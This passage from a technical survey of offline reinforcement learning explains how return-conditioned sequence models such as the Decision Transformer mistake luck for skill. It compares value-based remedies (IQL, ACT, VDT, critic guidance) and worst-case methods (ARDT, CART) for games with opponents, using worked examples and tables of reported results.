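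The largest tests used a maze task with noisy rewards and simulated robots whose actions were altered by random noise before reaching the simulator. Dichotomy of Control and the variational method generally did better than the Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control had its clearest advantage on the harder robots, such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The variational method was sensitive to its information limit and failed on a reaching task with β = 1, so Yang and colleagues gave it the best of three values. They used β = 1 throughout for their own method, Dichotomy of Control. The Decision Transformer had only one target per task, such as 6,000 for HalfCheetah, and tuning that target might have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues did not run ESPER in any of these tests.

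### Objections to ESPER and limits of both methods

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not account for random rewards. Its adversarial term covers only next states, so it would not penalize a code for recording that a bet paid off if the payment left the next state unchanged. The objection applies to ESPER as Paster and colleagues define it, with a clustering network that receives the whole trajectory. But in their pseudocode the network receives only states and actions, so luck in the reward can enter the code only if it affected what the agent did next. Predicting the reward along with the next state would fix the problem.

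They also object that ESPER still conditions on a return, albeit an expected one. Two clusters with very different behaviour can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average mixes them. In theory, this does no harm, because if both clusters satisfy the condition of Theorem 2.1, so does their union, and the mixed policy earns the same average. The problem arises when a network averages the actions. Suppose half the drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with equal average returns. A network trained with squared error would predict the mean steering angle and drive into the obstacle. Conditioning on the cluster's code instead of its average return avoids this, as long as the two behaviours have different codes.

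Adversarial training is a weakness of both methods. Paster and colleagues warn that it can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that results may vary from run to run because many different clusterings can fit the same data. Adversarial training also depends on a good model of outcomes. If ESPER's transition predictor or the scoring network in Dichotomy of Control is too weak to use the luck in a code, the penalty disappears even though the luck remains. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is free of luck.

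Neither method solves the stitching problem. In the earlier two-depot example, no northern driver took the correct exit, so there is no northern cluster or code with a return of 1 to choose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Later tests and successors

Independent tests of ESPER have had mixed results. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) trained it on other Connect Four data and varied the opponent's strength. Against the weakest opponent, ESPER averaged 0.44 and the Decision Transformer 0.18. ESPER stayed ahead against stronger opponents, but both lost almost every game to a perfect one. They also tested both methods on simulated robots facing hostile disturbances, comparing the worst return over eight disturbance policies. This is a harsh test for ESPER, which aims for a good average. ESPER beat the Decision Transformer on all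 three HalfCheetah datasets and two of the three Walker2d datasets, but did worse on all three Hopper datasets, where it scored 63 to 103 and the Decision Transformer scored 112 to 330.

The adversarial term may not always be necessary. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* describes a model that also learns a latent variable for each trajectory, but by maximum likelihood and without an adversary. It scored 0.99 on the Connect Four task, the same as ESPER. The paper suggests that a more flexible distribution over the latent variable can serve the same purpose as the adversarial term. But both scores are close to the maximum, so this task can't show which method would perform better with more randomness.

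Two recent planners keep luck out of their codes by hiding information from the encoder. L-MAP encodes each sequence of actions twice, once with its return and once without. It takes the code from the encoding without the return, and a loss term pulls the two encodings together so that the decoder can still predict returns. Luo and colleagues describe ESPER as related work but did not test it.

*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the later planner, I-TAP, which is designed for environments with hidden conditions, such as an unknown load on a robot. I-TAP hides the return-to-go at every step, partly because a target return can depend on luck. But it uses the rewards from the few most recent stretches of the episode to help infer the hidden condition. Those rewards have already arrived, so using them assumes no future luck. I-TAP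 matched or beat strong offline methods on robot tasks with and without randomness.

Other successors condition on learned values. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) uses them to average over random transitions in games with an opponent. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. In the game 2048, ACT reached the 128 tile every time and outperformed ESPER.

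## Do learned values remove the bias, and what do they cost?

Learned values remove optimism bias if they average over the environment's possible outcomes before the method compares actions. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the value-based method that did well in the driving tests, works this way. Several Transformers that use learned values remove the bias only with certain settings, because lucky outcomes can still bias the labels or the value estimates. Learning values also brings back difficulties that return conditioning avoided, especially when rewards arrive late.

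### Averaging before choosing

Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of the state itself. A *Bellman backup* computes both from the values of the next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over s′ of V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

In the five-state example, averaging gives 0 for a1 and 5 for a2, and only then does the maximum pick a2.

In the ten-step game, the calculation starts at the last step, where the sure payment is worth 0.5 and the bet is worth 0. Each earlier step adds 0.5, so the whole game is worth 5. Points already lost don't enter the calculation, so an agent that has lost three bets still takes the sure payments.

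An offline learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can train a network on recorded steps by minimising the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + V(s′). The best prediction under this loss is the mean, so lucky and unlucky next states count in proportion to how often they occurred. If the data contained only one episode with a1, and that episode won, the estimate for a1 would be 10. More data would correct this error, but not the bias from return conditioning. Unrecorded causes, such as the couriers' phone calls, cause errors in both methods.

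Taking the maximum causes a separate problem offline. A network outputs a value for any action, including actions that never occur in the data, and the maximum tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the values of such actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) estimates the maximum without evaluating any action outside the data.

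### Expectile regression

Their tool is *expectile regression*. Ordinary regression penalises the difference u between an observed value and its estimate by u². Expectile regression uses

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low therefore has weight τ, and one that is too high has weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, the best estimate is the mean. With τ = 0.9, estimating too low costs nine times as much as estimating too high, so the best estimate moves towards the largest values.

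Suppose half the values are 0 and half are 5, like the Q-values of a1 and a2 in the five-state data. The best estimate m balances the two kinds of error:

τ × (5 − m) = (1 − τ) × m

This gives m = 5τ, which is 2.5 for τ = 0.5, 4.5 for τ = 0.9 and 4.95 for τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best action in the data.

The estimate can be far too low if the best action is rare. If the behaviour policy took a2 only 1% of the time, the estimate with τ = 0.9 would be 0.42 instead of 5. A larger τ helps but makes training harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues tune it for each type of task.

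### How an expectile can reward luck

Kostrikov and colleagues reject the shortcut of training Q(s, a) directly with the expectile loss on r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next recorded action. Their reason is that s′ depends on random transitions, so a high value may come from a "lucky" sample and not from a good action. In the five-state example, the shortcut would take the expectile of 10 and −10 for a1, and of 6 and 4 for a2.

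IQL uses two losses instead. Leaving out the discount, it minimises

- for V: the average of L(Q(s, a) − V(s))
- for Q: the average of (r + V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The loss for Q averages over next states, so Q(s, a) no longer contains the chance outcome of a single transition. The expectile then applies only to differences between actions.

| τ | Shortcut, value of a1 | Shortcut, value of a2 | IQL, value of a1 | IQL, value of a2 | IQL, value of the starting state |
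|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5.4 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 5.98 | 0 | 5 | 4.95 |

The shortcut selects a1 once τ exceeds about 0.78. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for the simulated walking robots and 0.9 for AntMaze, so in this example the shortcut would select the right action at one of their settings and the wrong action at the other.

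Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))), where Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's *advantage*. With β = 1, a2 gets about 148 times the weight of a1, and the policy takes a2 99% of the time. If all rewards were a tenth as large, the policy would take a2 only 62% of the time, so β has to suit the scale of the rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL in a small maze where a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random state. The data contained one optimal episode and 99 random ones. IQL's values came close to the true ones, while a method that improves on the behaviour policy only once produced values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal. This shows that IQL can learn values despite randomness, but they didn't test return conditioning or the shortcut. On the six AntMaze datasets, where the dynamics aren't random,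 IQL averaged 63.0, CQL 50.6 and the Decision Transformer 18.7.

### Conditioning on an advantage

ACT, the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer of Gao and colleagues, keeps the supervised training of the Decision Transformer but replaces the return-to-go with an estimated advantage. ACT first trains two networks to estimate Q and V, then uses them to label each recorded step with an advantage. An encoder processes the history of states and actions without these labels, and a decoder queries the encoded history with the current advantage and outputs the action. At run time, another network sets the target advantage by predicting a high expectile (0.98) of the labels for the current state, so the user doesn't have to choose a target.

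Whether this removes the bias depends on how the program computes the label. Gao and colleagues offer two estimators. One is Q(s, a) − V(s). The other adds up the rewards that actually followed over one or more steps, adds the value of the state reached, and subtracts V(s). In the five-state example, where the behaviour policy averages 2.5, they give these labels:

| Recorded episode | Label from what followed | Label from Q − V |
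|---|---|---|
| a1, return 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| a1, return −10 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| a2, return 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| a2, return 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The kind of label determines whether a high target selects a1 or a2. Gao and colleagues used Q − V labels in their stochastic tests and labels based on what followed the action in their other tests. They note that their method is equivalent to conditioning on the return when the labels are based on the whole remaining episode.

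Luck can also inflate V, because ACT trains V with an expectile of r + V(s′) taken over the sampled next states as well as the actions. With an expectile of 0.9, the starting state in the five-state example would get a value of 7.5, although the best policy earns 5. Gao and colleagues state that the estimate approaches the best achievable value as the expectile approaches 1, but this is true only if the dynamics are deterministic. Their stochastic tests avoid the problem by using an expectile of 0.5, which is the ordinary mean. V then estimates the behaviour policy's value, so ACT gives up the repeated improvement that dynamic programming can provide.

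With these settings, ACT succeeded in 2048 and outperformed the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random noise added to their actions. Cloning the top tenth of episodes by return got sharply worse results as training went on, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting those episodes.

Advantage conditioning has since spread to large robot models. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained one to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Its value network learns from the returns that robots received. The advantage estimate combines the rewards over the next few steps with the predicted value after them, so it averages over later luck but keeps the luck within those steps. The model is told only whether the advantage is high, which limits the bias from that luck. In the five-state example, a cutoff of zero would mark every a2 episode and half of the a1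 episodes as high. Conditioning on a high advantage would then choose a2 two times in three and raise the average return from 2.5 to 3.33. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures, but these experiments didn't vary the amount of randomness.

Other labels called advantages don't remove any luck. *D&A* (2026), which also trains robots, subtracts the same overall average from every observed return. This leaves the order of the returns unchanged, so a lucky return of 10 still ranks highest.

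### Adding values to the loss

Another approach keeps the target return and uses learned values to correct the resulting actions. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a critic to predict the mean and spread of the return after each action. The Transformer's loss then penalizes predicted actions whose mean return, as estimated by the critic, differs from the target.

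The motivating example, taken from Dichotomy of Control, is a choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a sure 10. The critic's means rank the two actions correctly. But the penalty divides the gap between mean and target by the predicted spread, which is about 10 points for the gamble and close to zero for the sure payment. The gamble therefore gets the smaller penalty when the target is 100, while the sure payment gets no penalty when the target is 10, so the method still depends on a sensible target.

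Zheng, Shen and colleagues, in *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (2025), use values more extensively. Their method, VDT, learns V with IQL's expectile over actions. It trains Q on the sum of several recorded rewards plus the value of the state that follows them. The squared error averages out the luck in those rewards, although the later actions in each stretch are still the behaviour policy's. The Transformer continues to receive a return-to-go, and the values affect its decisions in three places:

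- The training loss gives more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage.
- An extra term in the loss favours predicted actions with a high Q-value.
- At run time, the model proposes an action for each of several target returns, predicts five steps ahead, and takes the action with the highest total of Q-values.

The weights alone wouldn't help in the five-state example with a target of 10, because only a1 occurs with that return. The choice at run time can correct the error if another target, such as 6, leads the model to propose a2.

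Zheng and colleagues write that VDT excels in stochastic scenarios, but their main experiments, on D4RL and Atari, don't vary the amount of chance. VDT averaged 84.1 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 76.5 for IQL and 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. In a medium-sized maze, adding the choice at run time raised VDT's score from 40.5 to 60.3. The D4RL results support the claim that values improve stitching, but the tasks are nearly deterministic, so the results don't show whether lucky outcomes mislead VDT.

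### Comparisons under controlled noise

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added random noise to the actions of simulated robots. With moderate noise and good training data, the Decision Transformer and CQL lost similar shares of their scores. With more noise and poorer data, CQL was more robust. However, the noise was added only during testing. The training data came from deterministic tasks, so the noise did not affect any of the recorded returns. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy copes with disturbances and provides little evidence about optimism bias.

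*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) trained and tested agents under the same random conditions. The simulated mobile network has three base stations and five moving users. The agent adjusts the signal strength a user needs to connect to each station, and the reward measures the quality of service. The data contain 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. The randomness comes from the users' movements and from *fading*, random changes in signal strength that affect the rewards but not the recorded states. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

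| Condition | Decision Transformer | Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users stay within small areas | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Users move widely | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Wide movement, half the expert data removed | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Wide movement, mild fading | 83.6 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
| Wide movement, moderate fading | 84.2 | 82.4 | 89.3 |
| Wide movement, strong fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

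Most of these differences are uncertain. Each score averages 30 test episodes, and with wide movement the standard deviations range from 47 to 66 points. The Decision Transformer trails CQL by nearly three standard errors under strong fading, while CQL leads the critic-guided version by less than one. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

The experiment with less expert data tests the effect of luck most directly. When users move widely, the mediocre policy sometimes earns more than the expert by chance. Removing half of the expert episodes makes these lucky episodes a larger share of the high returns, and the Decision Transformer lost 21.6 points. When Helson and colleagues removed half of both kinds of data, it lost only 8.3 points, although it had fewer episodes to learn from. The composition of the data therefore seems to matter more than the amount, as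 Bayes' rule implies for return conditioning. CQL lost less than four points in both cases.

Helson and colleagues also tried the Q-learning Decision Transformer, which relabels the data with CQL's values. It scored 78.3 with wide movement, the lowest of the four methods. They attribute this to CQL's value estimates, which ranked actions correctly but were often unrealistic in size. The relabelling rule is also unsuited to removing the effect of luck. It works backwards through each episode and takes the larger of the relabelled return-to-go and the learned value, so it can raise a label after bad luck but never lowers one after good luck.

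Adding wind to a simulated moon landing produced a milder version of the same pattern. The Decision Transformer's score fell from 90.4 to 83.5, while the critic-guided version stayed at about 92. CQL's score fell from 101.2 to 96.9. Learned values reduced the effect of chance in these tests, but CQL got the highest scores without using a Transformer.

### The costs of learning values

Most value-based methods rely on *bootstrapping*, which means training a value estimate on other estimates. If a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, information about it must pass back through many estimates, and each can add an error. Bhargava and colleagues moved all rewards in the D4RL locomotion data to the last step. CQL's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, the Decision Transformer averaged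 88.0, ACT 81.7, IQL 62.7 and CQL 13.4.

The Decision Transformer uses the recorded return directly, so it credits a late reward to every earlier step without error. This is its strength here, but it also causes the optimism bias, because the model credits lucky rewards in the same way. Training a value network on complete recorded returns is a compromise that averages over luck without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues chose this approach for their robots because it was simple and highly reliable, though they consider it less optimal than learning Q from data produced by other policies. The network learns the value of the behaviour policy, not of the best policy that the data could support.

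Learned values also require more tuning. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting the expectile too high cut IQL's total score by 16.2%, and leaving out reward rescaling cut it by 17.2%. The Critic-Guided Decision Transformer did worse than the plain Decision Transformer under mild and moderate fading. Helson and colleagues suspect that its larger number of settings, which are hard to tune offline, was the cause.

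Adding learned values gives up much of the simplicity that made sequence modelling attractive. The Decision Transformer has one network trained with one loss. ACT needs networks for Q, V and the target as well as its Transformer, and Gao and colleagues found that training became unstable when they used the Decision Transformer's original architecture. VDT has nearly nine times as many parameters as IQL and took about five hours to train offline, compared with one hour for IQL.

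If the values rank the actions correctly, a small policy network can use them, as in IQL. A Transformer is more useful when the history contains relevant information that the current state leaves out. Helson and colleagues suggest that this is why the Decision Transformer performed similarly to CQL when users moved widely and there was no signal fading. The users walked in straight lines, so past signal strengths helped to predict future ones, and CQL had only the current signal strengths.

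## What changes when the outcome depends on an opponent?

An opponent adds a second error to optimism bias. Selecting episodes with a high return also selects those in which the opponent played badly, much as it selects lucky coin tosses. Unlike the odds of a coin, though, the opponent can change, and the agent may later meet one that plays far better than the one in the data. Averaging over the recorded outcomes corrects for the selection but not for the change of opponent. Planning for the worst reply guards against that change, but it may lower the return if the other agent turns out to be harmless.

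The same player's average result can change greatly with the strength of the opponent. For their Connect Four experiments, Tang and colleagues recorded games in which the first player chose the best move 30% of the time and otherwise moved at random. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this player averaged 0.49 against an opponent who chose the best move 10% of the time, and −0.23 against one who did so 50% of the time.

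### A game with one reply

Tang and colleagues motivate their method, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT), with a game in which each player moves once. The learner chooses a0 or a1, and the opponent sees the choice and replies. With one payoff filled in, the learner gets 0, 5 or 6 after a0 and 1 or 6 after a1, depending on the reply. Both players moved at random in the data.

Against this random opponent, a0 averages 3.67 and a1 averages 3.5, so a0 is slightly better. But if the opponent always picks the most damaging reply, a0 yields 0 and a1 yields 1.

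With a target return of 6, Bayes' rule gives a0 a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 and a1 a weight of 1/2 × 1/2, so the Decision Transformer takes a0 40% of the time. Methods that condition on the expected return, such as ESPER, label a0 with 3.67 and a1 with 3.5, so they take a0 every time when given a high target.

| Label used for conditioning | Action taken | Average against the recorded opponent | Average against the best opponent |
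|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 6 | a0 40%, a1 60% | 3.57 | 0.6 |
| Highest expected return | a0 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Highest worst-case return | a1 | 3.5 | 1 |

The expected return corrects for selection and gives the best result of the three against the recorded opponent, but it gives the worst result against the strongest opponent.

A lower target would make the Decision Transformer choose correctly here, because only a1 ever gives a return of 1. But the earlier gambling game shows that lowering the target doesn't always work. Suppose an opponent, rather than a coin, decides whether each gamble wins. A model with a target of 1 still takes the small gamble one time in three, and the opponent makes that gamble lose every time. The average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−6) ≈ −1.33, compared with −0.17 when a coin decided.

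### The opponent that a target assumes

Theorem 1 of the ARDT paper describes an opponent against whom a conditioned policy is sure to reach its goal. Write ā for the opponent's reply, h for the history up to the current state, and I(τ) = z for the label the user asks for. The policy always achieves the label z if

P_new(ā | h, a) = P(ā | h, a, I(τ) = z)

The theorem assumes that the new opponent replies as the recorded opponent did in the episodes labelled z. It also assumes that the label doesn't change the probability of the next state once both players' actions are known. Games such as chess and Go satisfy the second assumption because the two moves determine the next position. The proof adds the opponent's replies as a third set of factors to the earlier comparison of predicted and real trajectories.

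For a return of 6 in the one-step game, the opponent in the theorem always gives the learner 6 points. For an expected return, the opponent plays at random, as in the data.

Tang and colleagues argue that with worst-case labels and enough data, the opponent in the theorem comes close to the best possible one, but this isn't true of their own one-step game. The worst-case label there depends only on the learner's action, so the episodes labelled 1 are all the episodes with a1, and half of them contain the generous reply. The learner is still protected because the label means that no recorded reply to a1 gave a return below 1, so an opponent who keeps to those replies can't push the return any lower.

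### Relabelling with the worst reply

ARDT replaces each recorded return-to-go with an estimate of the return under best play by both sides. It trains two networks, W(s, a) for the value of an action before the opponent replies and Q(s, a, ā) for its value afterwards. Leaving out the history, which both networks also receive, the intended values are

W(s, a) = min over recorded replies ā of Q(s, a, ā)

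Q(s, a, ā) = r + average over s′ of (max over recorded actions a′ of W(s′, a′))

Both networks use expectile regression, the asymmetric loss from Implicit Q-Learning, so they never have to evaluate a move that is missing from the data. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit both networks to the recorded returns.
2. Hold W fixed, and move Q(s, a, ā) towards a high expectile (0.99) of r + W(s′, a′). This approximates the learner's best next action.
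3. Hold Q fixed, and move W(s, a) towards a low expectile (0.01) of Q(s, a, ā). This approximates the opponent's worst reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that information about the outcome spreads back to earlier moves.
5. Replace every return-to-go in the data with W(s, a), and train a Decision Transformer as usual.

In the one-step game, the low expectile gives a label of 0.11 for a0 and 1.05 for a1, so a high target selects a1. An expectile of 0.5 would give the averages, which would make the method equivalent to conditioning on the expected return. The ranking of the two actions switches at an expectile of about 0.28.

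The approximation is poor if the damaging reply is rare in the data, so a weak recorded opponent can still make the worst-case labels too high. Suppose an action led to a return of 6 in 99% of cases and 0 in the remaining 1%, because the recorded opponent seldom found that reply. The 0.01 expectile is then 3, although a strong opponent would hold the learner to 0.

### Connect Four and hostile forces on robots

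Tang and colleagues first tested ARDT on three small games, including the one-step game and the gambling game with an opponent. The 100,000 recorded episodes covered every possible sequence of play. Given a high target, ARDT earned the maximin return against the best opponent in all three games. ESPER also did so in the gambling game, where the sure payment is best both on average and in the worst case, but not in the other two.

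Connect Four has too many positions for the data to cover. The models trained on a mixture of weak and strong play, then moved first against opponents of varying strength. The table adds ARDT to the earlier comparison of ESPER and the Decision Transformer.

| Opponent's share of best moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.28 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.22 |
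| 70% | −0.57 ± 0.06 | −0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |
| 100% | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.98 ± 0.01 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |

ARDT's clearest advantage was against the 70% opponent, where it broke even while the other methods usually lost. But it lost every game to the perfect opponent. The first player in Connect Four can force a win, so a true maximin strategy, which secures the best worst-case result, would have won all of those games.

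In the robot experiments, the opponent also applies forces, and the robot's movement depends on a weighted sum of both sides' forces. The table adds ARDT to the earlier comparison of worst returns against eight such opponents and averages the results over three datasets per robot.

| Robot | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 247 | 78 | 431 |
| Walker2d | 411 | 437 | 469 |
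| HalfCheetah | 1,379 | 1,706 | 1,623 |

ARDT had the highest score on five of the nine datasets. Its lead was large only on Hopper, where its results also varied widely between training runs. When all three methods also received the opponent's past actions, ARDT led on only three datasets. The gains may have been modest partly because training alternated between the two networks for only 50 rounds, too few for information about late rewards to spread back to the start of the 1,000-step robot episodes. In Connect Four, 44 rounds were enough for games of at most 22 moves.

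Each method also used whichever target return worked best in trials against these opponents, which an offline learner couldn't run.

Caution reduced performance only slightly in these experiments. On one Hopper dataset without any opponent, ARDT averaged 747 and the Decision Transformer 809, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. In Connect Four against an opponent that chose the best move half the time, a somewhat higher expectile did better than the lowest one, which was too conservative.

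### When chance and an opponent act together

ARDT can become optimistic again if the environment is random as well as adversarial. The formula for Q averages over next states and takes the maximum only over the learner's actions. But the loss in step 2 applies one high expectile to recorded samples that differ in both next state and action, so it gives extra weight to lucky next states as well as good actions. Implicit Q-Learning avoids this error by using separate losses.

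In a 2025 follow-up, Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage game. The learner can take a safe action that pays 8, or a risky one. After the risky action, the opponent has two replies:

- The damaging reply leads to a poor position 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time.
- The other reply always leads to the good position.

The learner then makes a final choice, which pays at most 5 in the poor position and at most 15 in the good one. A competent opponent picks the damaging reply, so the risky action is worth

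0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6

and the learner should take the safe 8. With an exact maximum in place of the high expectile, ARDT would value the risky action at 15. With random play in the data and expectiles of 0.99 and 0.01, the label works out to about 12.4, still well above 8. A high target therefore selects the risky action. ARDT assumes the worst about the opponent and the best about chance.

The follow-up's method, the Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (CART), adds a third network, V(s), and gives each operation its own loss:

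- Q(s, a, ā) fits r + V(s′) with a squared error, which averages over chance.
- W(s, a) fits a low expectile of Q(s, a, ā), which looks for the opponent's worst reply.
- V(s) fits a high expectile of W(s, a), which looks for the learner's best action.

In the example, V is 5 in the poor position and 15 in the good one. The average value is 6 after the damaging reply and 15 after the other, so the risky action's minimum is 6 and CART chooses the safe action, which is worth 8. Despite its name, CART isn't cautious about chance, because it averages over random outcomes. If the rare payoff were 100 instead of 15, the risky action would be worth 14.5 and CART would choose it.

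An earlier test of ARDT with random outcomes did not reveal this problem. In a version of the one-step game where a1 sometimes failed, ARDT averaged about 0.9, compared with 0.49 for the Decision Transformer. The learner made only one decision in that game, so there were no later positions among which the high expectile could favor a lucky one.

The evidence for CART comes from five small synthetic games. Tang and colleagues tested it with 100,000 randomly played episodes that covered every possible course of play. CART had the highest average worst-case return and the least variation. They did not test it with incomplete data, and they left poker to future work.

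Poker would also challenge ARDT and CART's shared assumption that the opponent sees the learner's action before replying. If both players move at once, a good strategy may have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, every action loses to something, so all three get the same worst-case label of −1 and the model copies the data. If the recorded player chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 points per round against the model. Choosing all three equally often would guarantee an average of 0.

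Work on games with hidden information evaluates whole strategies rather than single actions. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) measures how much a learned strategy would lose to an opponent who knows the strategy exactly but sees only the information the game gives them. This test penalises predictable play, which can't be done by considering the worst case for each action separately.

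### Replies that the data leave out

ARDT and CART take the minimum over recorded replies, so neither can guard against a reply that no one made. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that no offline method can solve this problem in general. They construct two games that differ in a single payoff to the learner:

| Actions | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data? |
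|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| a1, b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| a2, b1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| a2, b2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |

The learner should take a1 in game 1, for a guaranteed 0.25, and a2 in game 2, for a guaranteed 0.75. The recorded data are the same in both games. If the learner scores each action by its minimum over recorded replies, a1 gets 0.25 and a2 gets 0.75, so it picks a2. In game 1, the opponent then plays b1 and the learner gets 0. If the learner instead assumed the worst about the missing entry, it would pick a1 and give up half a point in game 2.

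Cui and Du score a pair of strategies by how much the two players could gain in total by switching. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain, so the total is zero. For any offline method, however much data it has, the pair it chooses has a total of at least 0.25 in one of these two games.

An ordinary offline learner needs records of the states and actions that a good policy produces. In a game between two opposed players, the data must also include every reply the opponent could make to the learner's equilibrium strategy, and every alternative the learner could try against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Cui and Du call this condition *unilateral concentration* and prove that it is necessary and sufficient. Records of two experts playing each other may not meet it, because experts rarely make poor moves and the learner needs to see how those moves are refuted.

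Recent theory has improved the rate of learning without removing this requirement. Cui and Du's error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so 100 times more data makes it 10 times smaller. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) penalises strategies that move away from a reference policy and obtains a bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples itself. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) estimates the payoffs by least squares and solves the resulting game with a similar penalty. It doesn't use explicit pessimism about poorly covered actions, but it still requires unilateral coverage.

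### Chess as a game against the environment

Planning can also fail badly if the model leaves out the opponent's moves. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, tested this by training MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and searches over future moves, on about 3.5 million recorded chess games. The two-player version searches over both sides' moves. The single-player version searches over only its own moves and treats the opponent as part of an unknown environment, which it models as deterministic.

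The single-player version did far worse against the chess engine Stockfish, a drop that Ozair and colleagues call catastrophic. More search made it play worse, and tripling its training didn't help, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain the drop. Villaflor and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to the optimism bias of sequence models.

Ozair and colleagues blame the model's failure to account for the opponent's unseen moves. This could produce optimism because, in the game records, a player captures a queen only when the opponent left it exposed. A model that predicts the result from one side's moves would therefore associate "attack the queen, then capture it" with winning. A search would favour this plan even though a competent opponent would move the queen away, because the model would treat the planned capture as evidence of a blunder. The experiments didn't test this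 account directly.

The remedy that Ozair and colleagues propose still doesn't need a list of the opponent's legal moves. A network learns a set of discrete codes for the ways in which the position can change after the player's move. The search then alternates between the player's moves and these codes. At each code, it combines the code's predicted probability with a term that depends on the assumed environment:

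- In a *cooperative* environment, it favours codes with a high value for the player.
- In a *neutral* environment, it follows the predicted probabilities.
- In an *adversarial* environment, it favours codes with a low value for the player.

With the adversarial setting, the program played as well as two-player MuZero. It played less well with the neutral setting, and more search didn't seem to help. Ozair and colleagues explain that the neutral search plans for the average human in the data, whose play may differ greatly from Stockfish's. The neutral setting thus accounts for the variety of recorded replies but not for the change to a stronger opponent.

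The programs played 200 games per test, and both settings used the same learned codes, so the experiment is good evidence that the planning rule matters. But MuZero doesn't condition on a target return, so the experiment supports the general argument about opponents without measuring the Decision Transformer's bias.

### Choosing between the average and the worst case

The data can't settle whether to plan for the average or the worst case, because that depends on who the agent will meet. In the courier example, it depends on who controls the drawbridge:

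| Who controls the bridge | Suitable rule | Value of the bridge | Value of the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (down four times in five) | Average | 5.8 | 6 |
| A rival who raises it for the van | Minimum | 1 | 6 |
| A colleague who lowers it for the van | Maximum | 7 | 6 |

A courier loses 1 point per trip by mistaking the colleague for a rival, and 5 by mistaking the rival for a colleague. With payoffs like these, misplaced caution does less harm than misplaced trust. With other payoffs it can do more, as in the traffic experiments where worst-case planning left cars standing still.

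Maximin is the natural objective when the opponent is competent and gains what the learner loses. It can also be reasonable against a weaker opponent. In ARDT's one-step game, suppose the opponent finds the most damaging reply with probability x and otherwise replies at random. The robust action a1 then has the higher average return when x exceeds 1/7. This threshold is low because the two actions have nearly equal averages against a random opponent. It would be higher if a0 averaged much more than a1 against random play.

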